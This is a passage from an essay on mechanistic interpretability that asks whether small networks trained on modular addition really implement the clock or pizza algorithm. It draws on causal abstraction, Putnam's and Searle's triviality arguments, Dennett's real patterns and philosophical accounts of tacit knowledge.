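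How the network gets from input to output is a question of fact. If its units used arbitrary mixtures of matrix entries, each unit should produce many different values across the 120 rearrangements. But Stander and colleagues found that over 99% of the units in 228 trained networks varied less within cosets than overall, and in most of these units the variation within a coset was almost zero. When they removed the units that lacked this pattern, 126 of 128 S5 networks kept the same accuracy. Apart from the even-or-odd number, they found no evidence that any network looked up matrices or multiplied them.

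They then intervened on the S5 networks. Reversing the signs of both inputs to the units left accuracy at 100%, while reversing only one reduced it to zero, as the cancelling mechanism predicts. Replacing the units' response with an absolute value kept accuracy at 100% and lowered the loss, which the researchers argue the matrix account doesn't predict. But He and colleagues found that a network adding by rotation also keeps its accuracy after the same replacement, so this result is less decisive than the near-constant values within cosets.

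Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later tried to reconcile and verify the two accounts in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. The accounts are easy to reconcile on the inputs and scores, where one largely translates into the other, but a reconciliation must also explain the middle step, where their predictions differ.

### One algorithm for all of them

The coset account doesn't apply directly to addition modulo 113. Because 113 is prime, the only smaller group inside the full group contains just 0, so there are no useful cosets. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) address this by loosening the definition of a coset, and argue that the clock, the pizza and the coset method are all versions of one abstract algorithm.

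Their model is the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a class of evenly spaced numbers, and only one number below 91 belongs to both classes.

An approximate coset is a set of numbers that are close together on the circle at a given frequency, such as 5, 13 and 21 at frequency 14. A unit at that frequency responds almost equally to all three. The network combines approximate cosets from several frequencies, and the right answer is the number they have in common.

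McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Their formula implies that, with four random frequencies modulo 113, the right answer has at least an even chance of outscoring every other answer by more than a tenth of its own score. Nanda and colleagues found a similar number, three to five key frequencies. In trained networks with different moduli, the number of frequencies also grew roughly logarithmically. With a modulus of 66, which, unlike 113, is not prime, networks favoured frequencies that produce exact cosets.

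The researchers also replaced first-layer units with fitted waves, each the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b. Across a wide range of designs and training settings, this did not reduce accuracy.

This is good evidence that networks with different designs share a strategy, but the shared description is deliberately loose. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. The description covers both the clock and the pizza because it leaves out the step where they differ. The idea of an approximate coset also adds less than it may seem to, because any unit that responds as a wave is active over some stretch of the circle, and the definition counts any such stretch as an approximate coset. Most of the testable claims are about the waves and how few frequencies the network needs.

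The link to rearrangements is more tentative. McCracken and colleagues trained their networks on modular addition and took the coset result from Stander and colleagues. Their extension to all groups is a conjecture.

### Two routes from a doughnut to a circle

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argue that networks learn the same algorithm with ordinary attention as with constant attention, and that the pure clock circuit described by Zhong and colleagues doesn't occur naturally.

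The researchers start from the shape of the inputs. The number a is a point on one circle and b is a point on another, so each pair is a point on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Modular addition maps each point on the torus to a point on a single circle. The researchers hypothesize that all these networks approximate this map but go through different intermediate shapes. A network that begins by averaging the two inputs flattens the torus into a disc, while one that keeps them separate can preserve the whole torus until the next step.

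They tested this on the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. If attention had added the angles, all pairs with the same answer would reach the next layer at the same point on a circle. If it had averaged them, the pairs would spread over a disc. The supposed clock and pizza networks both produced a disc, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. They found the same in hundreds of newly trained networks.

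This contradicts part of what Zhong and colleagues said about their clock network, because a disc at that point means attention hadn't done the multiplication. But it doesn't show that the two designs produce the same algorithm. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues repeated the older tests, the results for individual networks overlapped considerably, and neither test sorted every network correctly. The two designs still differed clearly as groups, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues rate the gap in average gradient symmetricity as extremely strong. They also found that some units in the ordinary-attention networks had an extra component that depends on the sum, which they attribute to attention acting as a weak non-linear step.

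Their theorem can't rule out the clock by itself either, because it excludes products by assuming that each first-layer unit receives a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*. Measurements have to show that real units fit this assumption, and most do, but not all.

Networks that share the torus-to-circle map have less in common than networks that share an algorithm, because the map specifies what they compute but not the steps they take. In coordinates, the map is the pair of angle-addition identities, which is modular addition written for points on circles. Any network that puts its inputs on circles and ends with the right point on another circle must therefore approximate it.

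### Why a good fit can mislead

Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, show how easily an observer could mistake the clock algorithm for the pizza algorithm, or vice versa. They generated artificial scores from each formula, without using a trained network. Each formula explained 81% of the variance in the other's scores.

This overlap arises because the formulas differ only by the factor |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, which averages about 2/π and whose square averages about 1/2. The shared variance is the square of the first average divided by the second, which is 8/π², or about 0.81. Zhong and colleagues got a 75% fit from the wrong formula, not far below this figure. An observer who had never heard of the pizza algorithm could therefore fit the clock formula to a pizza network and be fairly satisfied.

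The same figure helps classify the network of Nanda and colleagues. Along each key direction in its units' activity, a single wave in a + b accounted for at least 93% of the variation. It would account for about 81% in a pure pizza network, so their main network isn't one. Their networks with poorer fits, which accounted for between 64% and 74% of the variation in the scores, are harder to classify on this evidence.

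To tell the algorithms apart in their own networks, Sager and colleagues measured how much adding the pizza formula to the clock formula improved the fit. The addition raised the explained variance by 0.19 for artificial pizza scores, but by at most 0.0012 for their trained networks, about as much as for random noise. Distance irrelevance was also high in the trained networks, between 0.976 and 0.990. These results rule out the pizza algorithm for these networks, which were fully connected and received the two numbers in separate blocks of switches. The results don't carry over to transformers, since Zhong and colleagues had found that keeping the two inputs separate tends to produce high distance irrelevance.

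Even after the pizza algorithm is ruled out, the clock formula is an incomplete description of the network's outputs. With standard training, it explained only 57% of the variance in the scores. Yet when the researchers fitted it on the training pairs and used it in place of the network, it answered every test pair correctly. The remaining variation differed so much between runs that they saw little sign of a second shared method.

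### The network's own description

Whether two networks use the same algorithm also depends on how much detail counts. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They test for this without specifying the algorithm. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task, then check whether the internal activity of one network's variants is more like that network's than the other's.

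Sun and Toneva compared networks built with hand-written methods for deciding whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the methods sorted the list and two counted its members. Networks with the same method matched closely. Those with different sorting methods had an average similarity score of 0.43, and sorting and counting networks scored only 0.01. So two networks that sort in different ways could count as alike in a broad comparison and as different in a finer one. Sun and Toneva argue that networks can be called equivalent only relative to a chosen level of abstraction.

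Distinguishing levels of description removes some of the apparent conflict in modular addition. A clock network and a pizza network both place the input numbers on circles at a few frequencies and favour the answer that scores highest across those frequencies combined. They use the same algorithm at that level, but different algorithms at the level of how they combine the two inputs' points on each circle.

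Differences at an even finer level can also matter. Sager and colleagues made the learning signal equally strong for every unit, which increased the number of units effectively in use from about 154 to 254 out of 256, while their tests still indicated the same algorithm. The networks that used fewer units later learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely because they had spare units to use.

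The same network can be described with sines, complex numbers or rotation matrices, and nothing in its weights favours one notation over the others. A description is better supported if it states a pattern that still holds when translated into another notation and correctly predicts what happens when someone alters the network. By that standard, the pizza algorithm describes the constant-attention network of Zhong and colleagues better than the clock algorithm does, even though either would give the right answers. For the networks with ordinary attention, the best-supported description is probably a mixture, with a good deal of averaging and some multiplication.

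If the constant-attention network understands its own method, it understands a way of averaging points on circles. Crediting it with the clock algorithm would be a factual mistake, and crediting it with trigonometry would confuse the method with the language people use to describe it. The standard for choosing between descriptions can favour one over another, but there are general proofs that several descriptions can pass the same tests, so winning a comparison doesn't yet show that the algorithm is really in the network.

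## Checking that the algorithm is in the network and not only in the description

A description of a network can do better than the alternatives because of choices its writer made, rather than because the network runs the algorithm described. Any claim that a physical system carries out an algorithm relies on a translation, a rule that matches states of the system to steps of the algorithm. In the modular addition network of Nanda and colleagues, the translation treats the units' activity along ten directions as cosines and sines at five frequencies. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle both argued for something close to the claim that a suitable translation exists for every object and every algorithm. If that were true, finding one for this network would tell us nothing about it.

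### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Putnam was attacking the theory that having a mind is a matter of running the right program. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he claimed to prove that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton. A finite-state automaton is a very simple abstract computer, with a list of states and a table that gives the next state for each one. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through the proof for a system such as a rock and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B:

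1. Divide the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute intervals, and let s1 to s7 stand for the physical conditions that the rock passes through in each.
2. Assume that the rock is never in exactly the same total condition twice. (Putnam's reason is that radiation from changing surroundings always reaches it.) The seven sets of conditions therefore don't overlap.
3. Count the rock as being in state a whenever it is in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and in state b whenever it is in s2, s4 or s6.
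4. Translate a as A and b as B.

Under this translation the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton requires. The method works for an automaton of any size, because the rock is always entering a new physical condition that can be given the next label. Someone could make the rock compute 55 + 71 modulo 113 by translating its condition at 12:00 as 55, at 12:01 as 71 and at 12:02 as 13.

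According to Chalmers, Searle (1990) similarly argued in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that his wall implements WordStar, a word-processing program, under the right interpretation. Searle concluded that observers assign computation to a system and that it is not part of the system's physics. The philosopher Oron Shagrir points out that, on these arguments, a human and a rock would have the same functional organization. If these arguments were right, saying that a network adds by rotation would only describe how Nanda and colleagues had chosen to label it.

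### What would have happened otherwise

Chalmers objects that Putnam's translation covers only what happened to the rock on one occasion. A system that implements the automaton must go from any state that translates as A to a state that translates as B, however it reached the first state. Some other critics object that "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" is not a natural physical state, but Chalmers doesn't rely on this, because he sees no objective way to separate natural states from unnatural ones.

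The rock's transitions are not reliable in this way, since a kick at 12:03 could have put it into a condition with no label. The translation also leaves out any states in the automaton's table that don't come up during the seven minutes. A rock with the labels 55, 71 and 13 has no condition that stands for 72, so the translation doesn't determine what the rock would have given for 55 + 72. A device that adds modulo 113 would have given 14.

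Chalmers then strengthens Putnam's argument. Suppose a system contains a reliable clock and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. The clock goes through a sequence of states, and each extra dial setting provides another sequence, which can represent automaton states that the first run missed. Any such system implements every automaton that takes no input. Chalmers concludes that we can't learn much about minds from automata without input, because they are too simple.

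An automaton with inputs is harder to fake, but a system can still count as implementing one if it has a dial, gives the right outputs and records every input. Because the record puts the system in a different state for each history of inputs, a translator can label each state however the automaton's table requires. A device with a dial and such a record that always outputs zero would then implement a program that checks whether each number is prime and outputs zero either way. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but accepts that it follows.

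Chalmers's solution is to require states with parts, each corresponding to a separate region of the physical system. The system must make the correct transition from every combination of part states. In a fake, every part would need to record the state of all the others. With three parts, the system would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. Chalmers concedes that such a fake remains logically possible, and he leaves the extra condition that would exclude it for future work.

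Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, rejects the appeal to what a system would have done under other conditions. He defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited time every open system goes through the sequence of states of an automaton executing a program. This may be a problem for a theory of consciousness, because it is odd to suppose that someone's experience depends on events that never occur. It matters less here, because the claim about the network is that one method produces all 12,769 answers, and researchers can run the network on every input.

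Requiring separate regions is a bigger problem. In the transformer, waves of every frequency share the same 128 numbers, and the cosine and sine of one frequency share units. By Chalmers's standard, the network would fail to implement the clock algorithm because its parts overlap. He suspected that the condition was too strong, since ordinary computers move a variable around in memory.

### Swapping parts between runs

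Causal abstraction is a more flexible test. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) treats the algorithm and the network as two systems, each made up of variables that affect one another. The algorithm describes the network if changing a variable in one has the same effect, after translation, as making the matching change in the other.

The main example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. It has four objects in two pairs, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

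An interchange intervention copies the value of a variable from one run into another. Suppose the first run has a matching pair followed by a mismatched pair, so the answer is no, and the second run starts with a mismatched pair. Copying the result for that pair into the first run makes both pairs count as mismatched, which changes the algorithm's answer to yes. The experimenter makes the corresponding swap inside the network and checks whether its answer changes too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

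The general condition is

τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i)).

Here L is the network, i is an alteration to it, ω(i) is the matching alteration to the algorithm H, and τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's. Altering the network, running it and translating the result must give the same state as making the matching alteration to the algorithm and running it.

Someone designing a network by hand can give each variable its own units, but trained networks are seldom organized that way. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier work on this task found no match between the algorithm and groups of individual units, but they found one after rotating the space of a layer's activity, which let them read the activity along new directions that each combined many units. The ten directions in the modular addition network relate the algorithm to the network's activity in much the same way.

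Swaps can test finer predictions than ablations can. If someone runs 2 + 3 and copies the activity along all ten directions into a run of 55 + 71, the clock algorithm implies that the answer should change from 13 to 5. If they copy only the two directions for frequency 52, and all five frequencies have equal weight, the score for 13 should fall from 5 to 3.58 while the score for 29 rises from 2.59 to 4.20. The network should then answer 29, which is wrong for both sums. The real network weights its frequencies unequally, so the exact result might differ, but someone who knew only that it adds modulo 113 would have no reason to expect an error like this.

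### Matching any algorithm to any network

Rotations are a limited class of translation, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't demand them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, removed the limit and proved what Geiger and colleagues regard as a stronger version of Putnam's result. For any network and any algorithm for the same task, a perfect translation exists under five assumptions:

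- The possible inputs form a list, even if the list never ends.
- No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different states.
- In every layer, each possible output has at least one state that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption plays the same role as the record of inputs in Chalmers's paper. Because a layer's state identifies the input, a translation can look up the values the algorithm's variables should have for that input, whether or not the network uses them. The third assumption guarantees that, after a swap, some state leads to the answer the algorithm predicts, and the translation can select that state.

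The modular addition network may well meet these assumptions. In an ideal clock network, 55 + 71 and 56 + 70 would end at exactly the same point on each circle, so it would be impossible to tell from the endpoints which pair of numbers was added. In a real network, small differences presumably remain, and an unrestricted translation could use them to match a clock network to the pizza algorithm, even if the network's answers hardly depend on them.

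A proof that a translation exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained a small network on the matching-pairs task, with four numbers for each object. They compared translations that left the units unchanged, rotated the activity, or used a second neural network to capture more complicated relationships.

With rotations, the match between the network and the pair-by-pair algorithm became much worse in the third layer. With the most flexible translations, the match was close to perfect in every layer, which removed the drop that a researcher might take as evidence about where the network does its comparing. The flexible translations also reached over 80% interchange accuracy on untrained networks with random weights. But accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of translation for an algorithm that copies the first object and then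 works out the answer in one step. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the translating network being too small.

They then used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters (adjustable numbers). In the task, a sentence introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and then says that Kristi gives something to someone. The model has to supply "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the names occur.

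Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. But the flexible translations matched the algorithm to models of every size, and matched it perfectly to the untrained versions. The largest model began to get the task right only around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer translation worked almost perfectly at every stage of training. The accuracy of rotations followed the model's own performance much more closely.

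An untrained model doesn't contain the algorithm in any useful sense. The translation probably learned the task itself, because the researchers had trained it to make the model give the predicted answers after swaps. It failed on sentences with names that weren't in its training data. In the other experiments, though, the translations worked on new examples even in untrained networks, so an ordinary test on unseen examples won't always expose the problem. Rotations are not a complete safeguard either, since they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

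### Implementing an algorithm without being explained by it

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and allow complicated translations. On their account, a network implements an algorithm if any translation satisfies the condition, because even a contrived one would, in principle, let someone control the network by thinking in terms of the algorithm. But they deny that every algorithm implemented in this sense explains what the network does.

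Another circuit for the matching-pairs task illustrates this. It computes the answer from all four objects in one step, while a side branch records whether the first pair matches. No part of it checks the second pair separately. A translation can still recover the second pair's result from the first pair's result and the answer, because if the first pair matches and the answer is yes, the second pair must match too. But setting the first pair's result without changing the second's requires rewriting part of the circuit, whereas a circuit that checked each pair separately would need only one value changed.

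Geiger and colleagues hold that a good explanation should predict behaviour nobody has yet observed. For example, if a child compares each pair separately, she should still succeed when arrows replace faces, provided she can tell up from down. A contrived translation can't provide such a prediction because it has no way to assign the new objects to the algorithm's existing variables. They also expect short, general algorithms to make good explanations, since learning systems tend to find compact solutions.

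They slightly overstate how hard Sutter and colleagues found it to learn the translations, since only those for the copying algorithm were hard to learn. The distinction between implementing and explaining is still a good one. But in their minimal sense, a network that solves modular addition could implement both the clock and the pizza, so knowing that it implements one of them doesn't tell us which method it uses. We then have to ask which translation gives the best explanation. Geiger and colleagues hold that this depends partly on the goals and interests of the people who want the explanation, but we can test whether a translation carries over to new inputs regardless of those interests.

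### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even without elaborate translations, many different explanations can pass the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network on XOR (exclusive or), which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for the researchers to list every possible subnetwork.

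In one search, they looked for subnetworks that compute XOR by themselves, then tried to read each unit as a logic gate such as AND or OR. In the other, they started with two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and looked for places in the network where these would fit.

| Test | What it checks | What passed perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit error | Whether a subnetwork gives the full network's answers by itself | 85 subnetworks |
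| Mapping consistency | Whether the units' activity agrees with the gates assigned to them | 535.8 readings per subnetwork on average, 45,543 in all |
| Interchange intervention accuracy | Whether swaps have the effects that the algorithm predicts | 159 placements, including some for each algorithm |

Preferring the explanation with the fewest parts didn't single one out either. In further experiments, as hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of explanations from the first kind of search rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. The researchers also searched the last few layers of a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 subnetworks that performed the task.

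One system can have several true descriptions at different levels. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels: what a system computes and why, the representations and algorithm it uses, and the physical mechanism that carries the algorithm out. For the modular addition network, these would be addition modulo 113, rotations at a few frequencies, and the attention heads and units. Differences in level don't explain the numbers for XOR, because Méloux and colleagues compared only explanations with the same aim and level of detail. They counted two explanations as incompatible if they proposed different algorithms or placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

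But XOR is an extreme case because its table has only four rows, so an explanation has to match very few facts. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute up to four gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates. A table of 12,769 sums should leave much less room for competing explanations, though this is an expectation, not a measurement.

A subnetwork that can compute XOR on its own also may not be the part the full network relies on. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal reason for leaving components out of an explanation. The rotation account meets that standard fairly well, because Nanda and colleagues showed through ablations that their network needs the activity along the ten directions and can do without the rest.

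### Patterns that compress and predict

Daniel Dennett's essay *Real Patterns* (1991) offers a middle position between Searle's view and the view that an algorithm must be in a system the way a part is in a machine. Dennett was writing about beliefs, but his proposal applies to patterns in general. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete record of it, whether or not anyone thinks of that description.

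His example is a picture of black and white bars with random specks. One way to store it is to record the colour of every dot. Another is to record the bars and list the dots that don't fit. When there are few specks, the list is short and the second method saves a lot of space. As the specks increase, the saving shrinks, until there is no pattern left to find. Someone who has noticed the bars can also guess the colour of a dot she hasn't seen better than chance.

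Suppose someone claims that an untrained network adds modulo 113. The crudest translation of its states into sums would list the state that each of the 12,769 input pairs produces, with the correct sum next to it. The sums alone would take about 87,000 bits, at about 6.8 bits for each choice among 113 answers. The translation would therefore be no shorter than a table of the answers, and it would make no prediction about a pair missing from the list.

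For the trained network, the translation has to specify which five of the 56 possible frequencies to use, which takes about 22 bits. It also has to include a general formula a few lines long and a weight for each frequency. It doesn't have to list the ten directions, because anyone with the frequencies can work them out from the network's output weights.

The comparison is a little unfair to the sceptic, who could use a cleverer translation that works out which two numbers went into the untrained network and then adds them by the ordinary rule, which is also short. But then the translation would do all the adding, and the network's own answers would still be wrong. A description of a pattern in the network has to shorten the record of what the network does, including what it does when nobody interferes. Taking the directions from the output weights also helps guard against finding the algorithm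 in a network that lacks it, because with random weights the activity along those directions would not be expected to follow the angle of the sum.

The plain rule, "a + b modulo 113", is a more serious rival to the rotation description. It is shorter and predicts every answer the trained network gives, so Dennett's test would favour it if only the answers needed explaining. But the network also gives each pair 113 scores, more than 1.4 million in total, and researchers can remove or swap its parts. The rotation description takes a few more lines, but unlike the plain rule, it predicts which wrong answers score close to the right one, and that copying frequency 52 between two sums should tend to produce a wrong answer.

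One worry about Dennett's test is that the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. In a language without the word "cosine", the description would have to explain how to calculate one, but that explanation would be the same length however many scores the description covered. A language could have a single word for the whole table of sums, but defining that word would require writing out the table.

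The test also allows more than one real pattern in the same data. Dennett accepted that two people could both predict successfully, one using a simple description with many exceptions and the other a more detailed description with few. This fits modular addition networks that combine some averaging with some multiplication. It also means that compression can rule out contrived translations and still leave thousands of explanations of similar length, as in the XOR network.

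### Our words and the network's workings

We choose the words, notation and level of detail used to describe the algorithm. Chalmers concedes to Searle that observers can choose among several descriptions of a system, but he holds that whether a given description fits the system is an objective question.

This doesn't mean that the algorithm's presence depends on us. Even if nobody had invented trigonometry, removing the activity along the same ten directions would have ruined the network's answers, and the untrained network would have lacked the pattern. The mechanism formed during training, before anyone had looked for it. People can also be wrong about which mechanism a network has, however useful they find their description. For example, someone could mistake a network that uses the "pizza" algorithm for one that uses the "clock" algorithm.

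## Telling a network that follows a rule from one that merely fits it

Nanda and colleagues' network does modular addition correctly, and it contains a mechanism that produces the answers. A falling stone also conforms to a mathematical law, but nobody supposes that the stone knows the law. If the network understands anything about its method, it must be more closely related to its rule than the stone is to the law. Philosophers of language have worked on a similar problem since the 1970s, because fluent speakers conform to a grammar that few of them can state.

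### Fitting and guiding

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, distinguished between fitting a rule and being guided by one. Behaviour fits a rule whenever the rule describes it correctly, as the law of falling bodies describes a falling stone. A rule guides behaviour only if it helps cause that behaviour, and for Quine this requires people to know the rule and be able to state it. He imagines two Danish schools that teach English using different grammars that allow exactly the same sentences. The boys all end up sounding alike, so both grammars fit every boy's speech, but each grammar guides only the boys who were taught it. Neither guides native speakers.

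By this standard the network merely fits the rule for modular addition, since it can't state any rule. But by the same standard native speakers, like the stone, merely fit rules too. Noam Chomsky and his followers proposed an intermediate case, in which speakers unconsciously follow one particular set of rules and not another set that allows the same sentences. Quine didn't rule this out, but he asked what could count as evidence for it. Asking speakers whether "ABC" really divides into AB and C, or into A and BC, is no use if we don't yet know what the question means. He would accept a difference in how speakers are disposed to behave in observable circumstances, as long as it went beyond which sentences they accept.

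Quine thought it trivial that speakers haven't learned each sentence separately, because there are infinitely many sentences. The network, however, has only 12,769 sums to learn and could in principle have stored them all. We therefore have to find out whether it has a rule or a list and, if it has a rule, which of several equivalent ones.

### A language with a hundred sentences

Gareth Evans took up both problems in "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981), using a language so small that someone could learn it as a list. It has ten names and ten predicates (expressions such as "is bald"), which combine into 100 sentences. The blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) sets out three theories of what a speaker of this language might know:

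- a list of 100 entries, each giving the meaning of one sentence
- 21 principles, one for each name, one for each predicate, and one for how a name and a predicate combine
- 20 principles, in which each predicate's own principle already states how it combines with a name

All three assign the same meanings to the 100 sentences, so a speaker's understanding of those sentences fits all three. They differ in what happens when the speaker learns or forgets something. A speaker with the list who forgets one entry stops understanding one sentence. A speaker with the 21 principles who forgets a name stops understanding the ten sentences that contain it, and one who forgets a name and a predicate stops understanding 19. If a speaker with the 21 principles works out a new name from one sentence, they should immediately understand nine more, while a speaker with the list would have to learn all ten.

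Evans proposed that to tacitly know a theory of meaning is to have a set of dispositions, one for each expression that has its own principle in the theory. The speaker needn't be able to state the principles, but the causes of the speaker's understanding must be divided in the same way as the theory.

Martin Davies found a problem with relying on patterns of loss. He imagined a speaker who stores the plain list of 100 meanings in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells that two types of nutrient keep alive. If the supply to a row or column fails, the speaker forgets ten related sentences at once. We'd expect the same loss from someone with separate principles for names and predicates, but this speaker has only a list, and the supply lines do not respond to the information in the cells.

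Davies therefore added a test of revision. If the speaker finds out that a name refers to someone else, changing that name's principle should alter all ten sentences, whereas with the grid the speaker would have to correct ten cells. Revision can also separate the 21 principles from the 20, because changing how names and predicates combine takes one correction with the 21 and ten with the 20. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* asks why nobody could invent another nutrient story to get round this test too. The worry is fair because Davies hasn't fully explained what makes a cause sensitive to information.

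### Damage, learning and revision in the network

These tests carry over to modular addition quite well. In an ideal clock network, the right answer's lead over a candidate d places away is the sum of 1 − cos(2πkd/p) over the key frequencies k. This doesn't depend on the numbers being added, so removing a frequency reduces the lead at a given distance by the same amount for all 12,769 sums. If the five key frequencies are equally weighted and frequency 52 is removed, the lead over a candidate 16 places away falls from 2.41 to 0.76, whether the sum is 55 + 71 or 2 + 3.

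Damaging other parts of the network should produce other patterns of errors. The list of 128 numbers for the symbol 55 works like a name in Evans's language, so scrambling it should disturb the 225 sums in which 55 is one of the numbers added. Scrambling the output weights for 13 should mainly disturb the 113 sums whose answer is 13. A network that stored every sum separately would lose sums one at a time.

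The ablations by Nanda and colleagues fit the first of these predictions, since removing any key frequency raised the loss significantly. But the loss is an average, so it doesn't show that performance fell equally on every sum.

Unlike Evans's list, real networks that memorise store many entries in the same weights, so damaging a few weights can make many sums slightly worse. A widespread drop in performance is therefore only weak evidence of a rule. A drop whose pattern follows the structure of addition is much better evidence. For a clock network, performance should fall evenly across all sums. For a pizza network, it should fall most at particular differences between a and b, which is what Zhong and colleagues found when they kept only one circle of their constant-attention network. This partly meets Quine's demand, because it distinguishes two equivalent rules by what the system does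 in observable circumstances, although those circumstances include deliberately damaging the network.

The learning test is simpler, because the network later solved sums it had never trained on. A list of the training sums would give us no reason to expect that.

Testing for revision takes more care. Overwriting the 128 numbers for 55 with those for 56 would make every sum containing 55 come out one higher (two higher for 55 + 55), whether the network followed a rule or had memorised the entire table, because it could no longer tell the two symbols apart. A better experiment would leave the inputs alone and rotate the activity for the sum on each key circle by the angle of one place, about 44.6 degrees at frequency 14. If the rotation account is right, all 12,769 answers should go up by one. There is no reason to expect such an orderly change from a network that memorised the table. This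 is a prediction from the algorithm, not a reported result.

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies Davies's account of tacit knowledge to transformers and argues that they can have such knowledge. Davies sets three conditions. The main one, causal systematicity, requires cases that share something in their meaning to share a cause as well. Budding explains that intervening on a shared cause changes every output of that type, while intervening on a memorised pair changes only one. Another condition, syntactic structure, requires related inputs to share a physical property that activates the common cause. The last condition is that the inputs and outputs must mean something.

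Davies himself doubted that neural networks could meet the condition about shared properties. In a network that spreads its representations over many units, "coffee" may produce different patterns in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that a language model only has to place related inputs close together. This looser standard isn't needed for the small network, because the symbol 55 always enters as the same 128 numbers, apart from a marker for its position.

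On the evidence so far, the network probably has the right causes and the right input properties for tacit knowledge. The condition on meaning is harder to establish. Budding thinks language models satisfy it because words conventionally refer to things, but a row of 113 switches has no conventional meaning outside the experiment.

### Knowledge that is good for only one thing

Even if the network meets every condition Davies set, the word "knowledge" may be too strong. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, argued that states of this kind help to cause beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. He called them subdoxastic, meaning below the level of belief.

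One of his examples is depth perception. Bela Julesz showed people two grids of random black and white dots, one to each eye. The grids were identical except that a section of one was shifted sideways. People saw that section in front of the rest or behind it and couldn't say why. Some state in the visual system must have registered the shift, but it would be odd to say that the viewers believed anything about dots on their retinas.

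Stich gives two reasons for the distinction. First, people can normally become aware of their beliefs and report them, but they can't do this with the workings of depth perception. Second, beliefs combine freely with other beliefs to produce new ones. Suppose a linguist believes a grammatical rule r, and also believes that if r is true, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She'll probably conclude that he is. An ordinary speaker might have the same rule stored in her language system and accept the same conditional, yet draw no conclusion, because she can't use the stored rule in the rest of her reasoning.

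Evans made a similar point about tacit knowledge in his 1981 paper, with the example of a rat that avoids a food that once made it sick. Someone who believes the food is poisonous can avoid it, warn the family, or take small doses to build up a tolerance, while the rat can only avoid it. Evans accepted that tacit knowledge of a language resembles the rat's state in this way, since people use it only to speak and understand.

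Taken literally, the objection doesn't apply to a network that has no other beliefs. Stich defined subdoxastic states by their role in causing beliefs, and the network has no beliefs for its states to cause. Its circles also aren't cut off from the rest of its reasoning, because it has no other reasoning and they take part in everything it does.

Comparing the network to a speaker with a stored rule is a poor defence of the network, because the speaker can also think about other matters. The network's circles serve one purpose, and it can't use them to notice that subtraction undoes addition or to check an answer. Spare units largely explain why some of Sager and colleagues' networks learned subtraction faster than others, so the difference is no sign that they reasoned from addition. The case that the network has a belief is weaker because it has no other beliefs with which its states could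 combine.

Perhaps the concept of belief doesn't apply clearly enough here for the question to have an answer. Stich (1979) took that view of animals in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* He thought the dispute was moot, and not for lack of information about animal psychology. Something similar may be true of the network, whose workings are far better known than any animal's.

*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* goes further and denies that tacit knowledge is knowledge at all, because it has no connection with reasons, justification or concepts. The philosopher Crispin Wright also objected that the causal pattern might show sensitivity only to the form of sentences, not to their meaning. Alexander Miller's chapter *Tacit Knowledge* (1997) defends Davies, arguing that Wright's own proposal presupposes the account he criticises.

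The dispute over the term "tacit knowledge" matters little in the network's case. The term can still mark a real difference between a system whose causal structure matches a rule and one that stores each answer separately. But it doesn't justify saying that the network believes the rule or knows how its own method works.

### When is an answer a mistake?

Knowing a rule also seems to involve being able to make mistakes in applying it. A stone never breaks the law of falling bodies. If it fell differently, we would say that the law was wrong or that some other force was acting, not that the stone had made a mistake.

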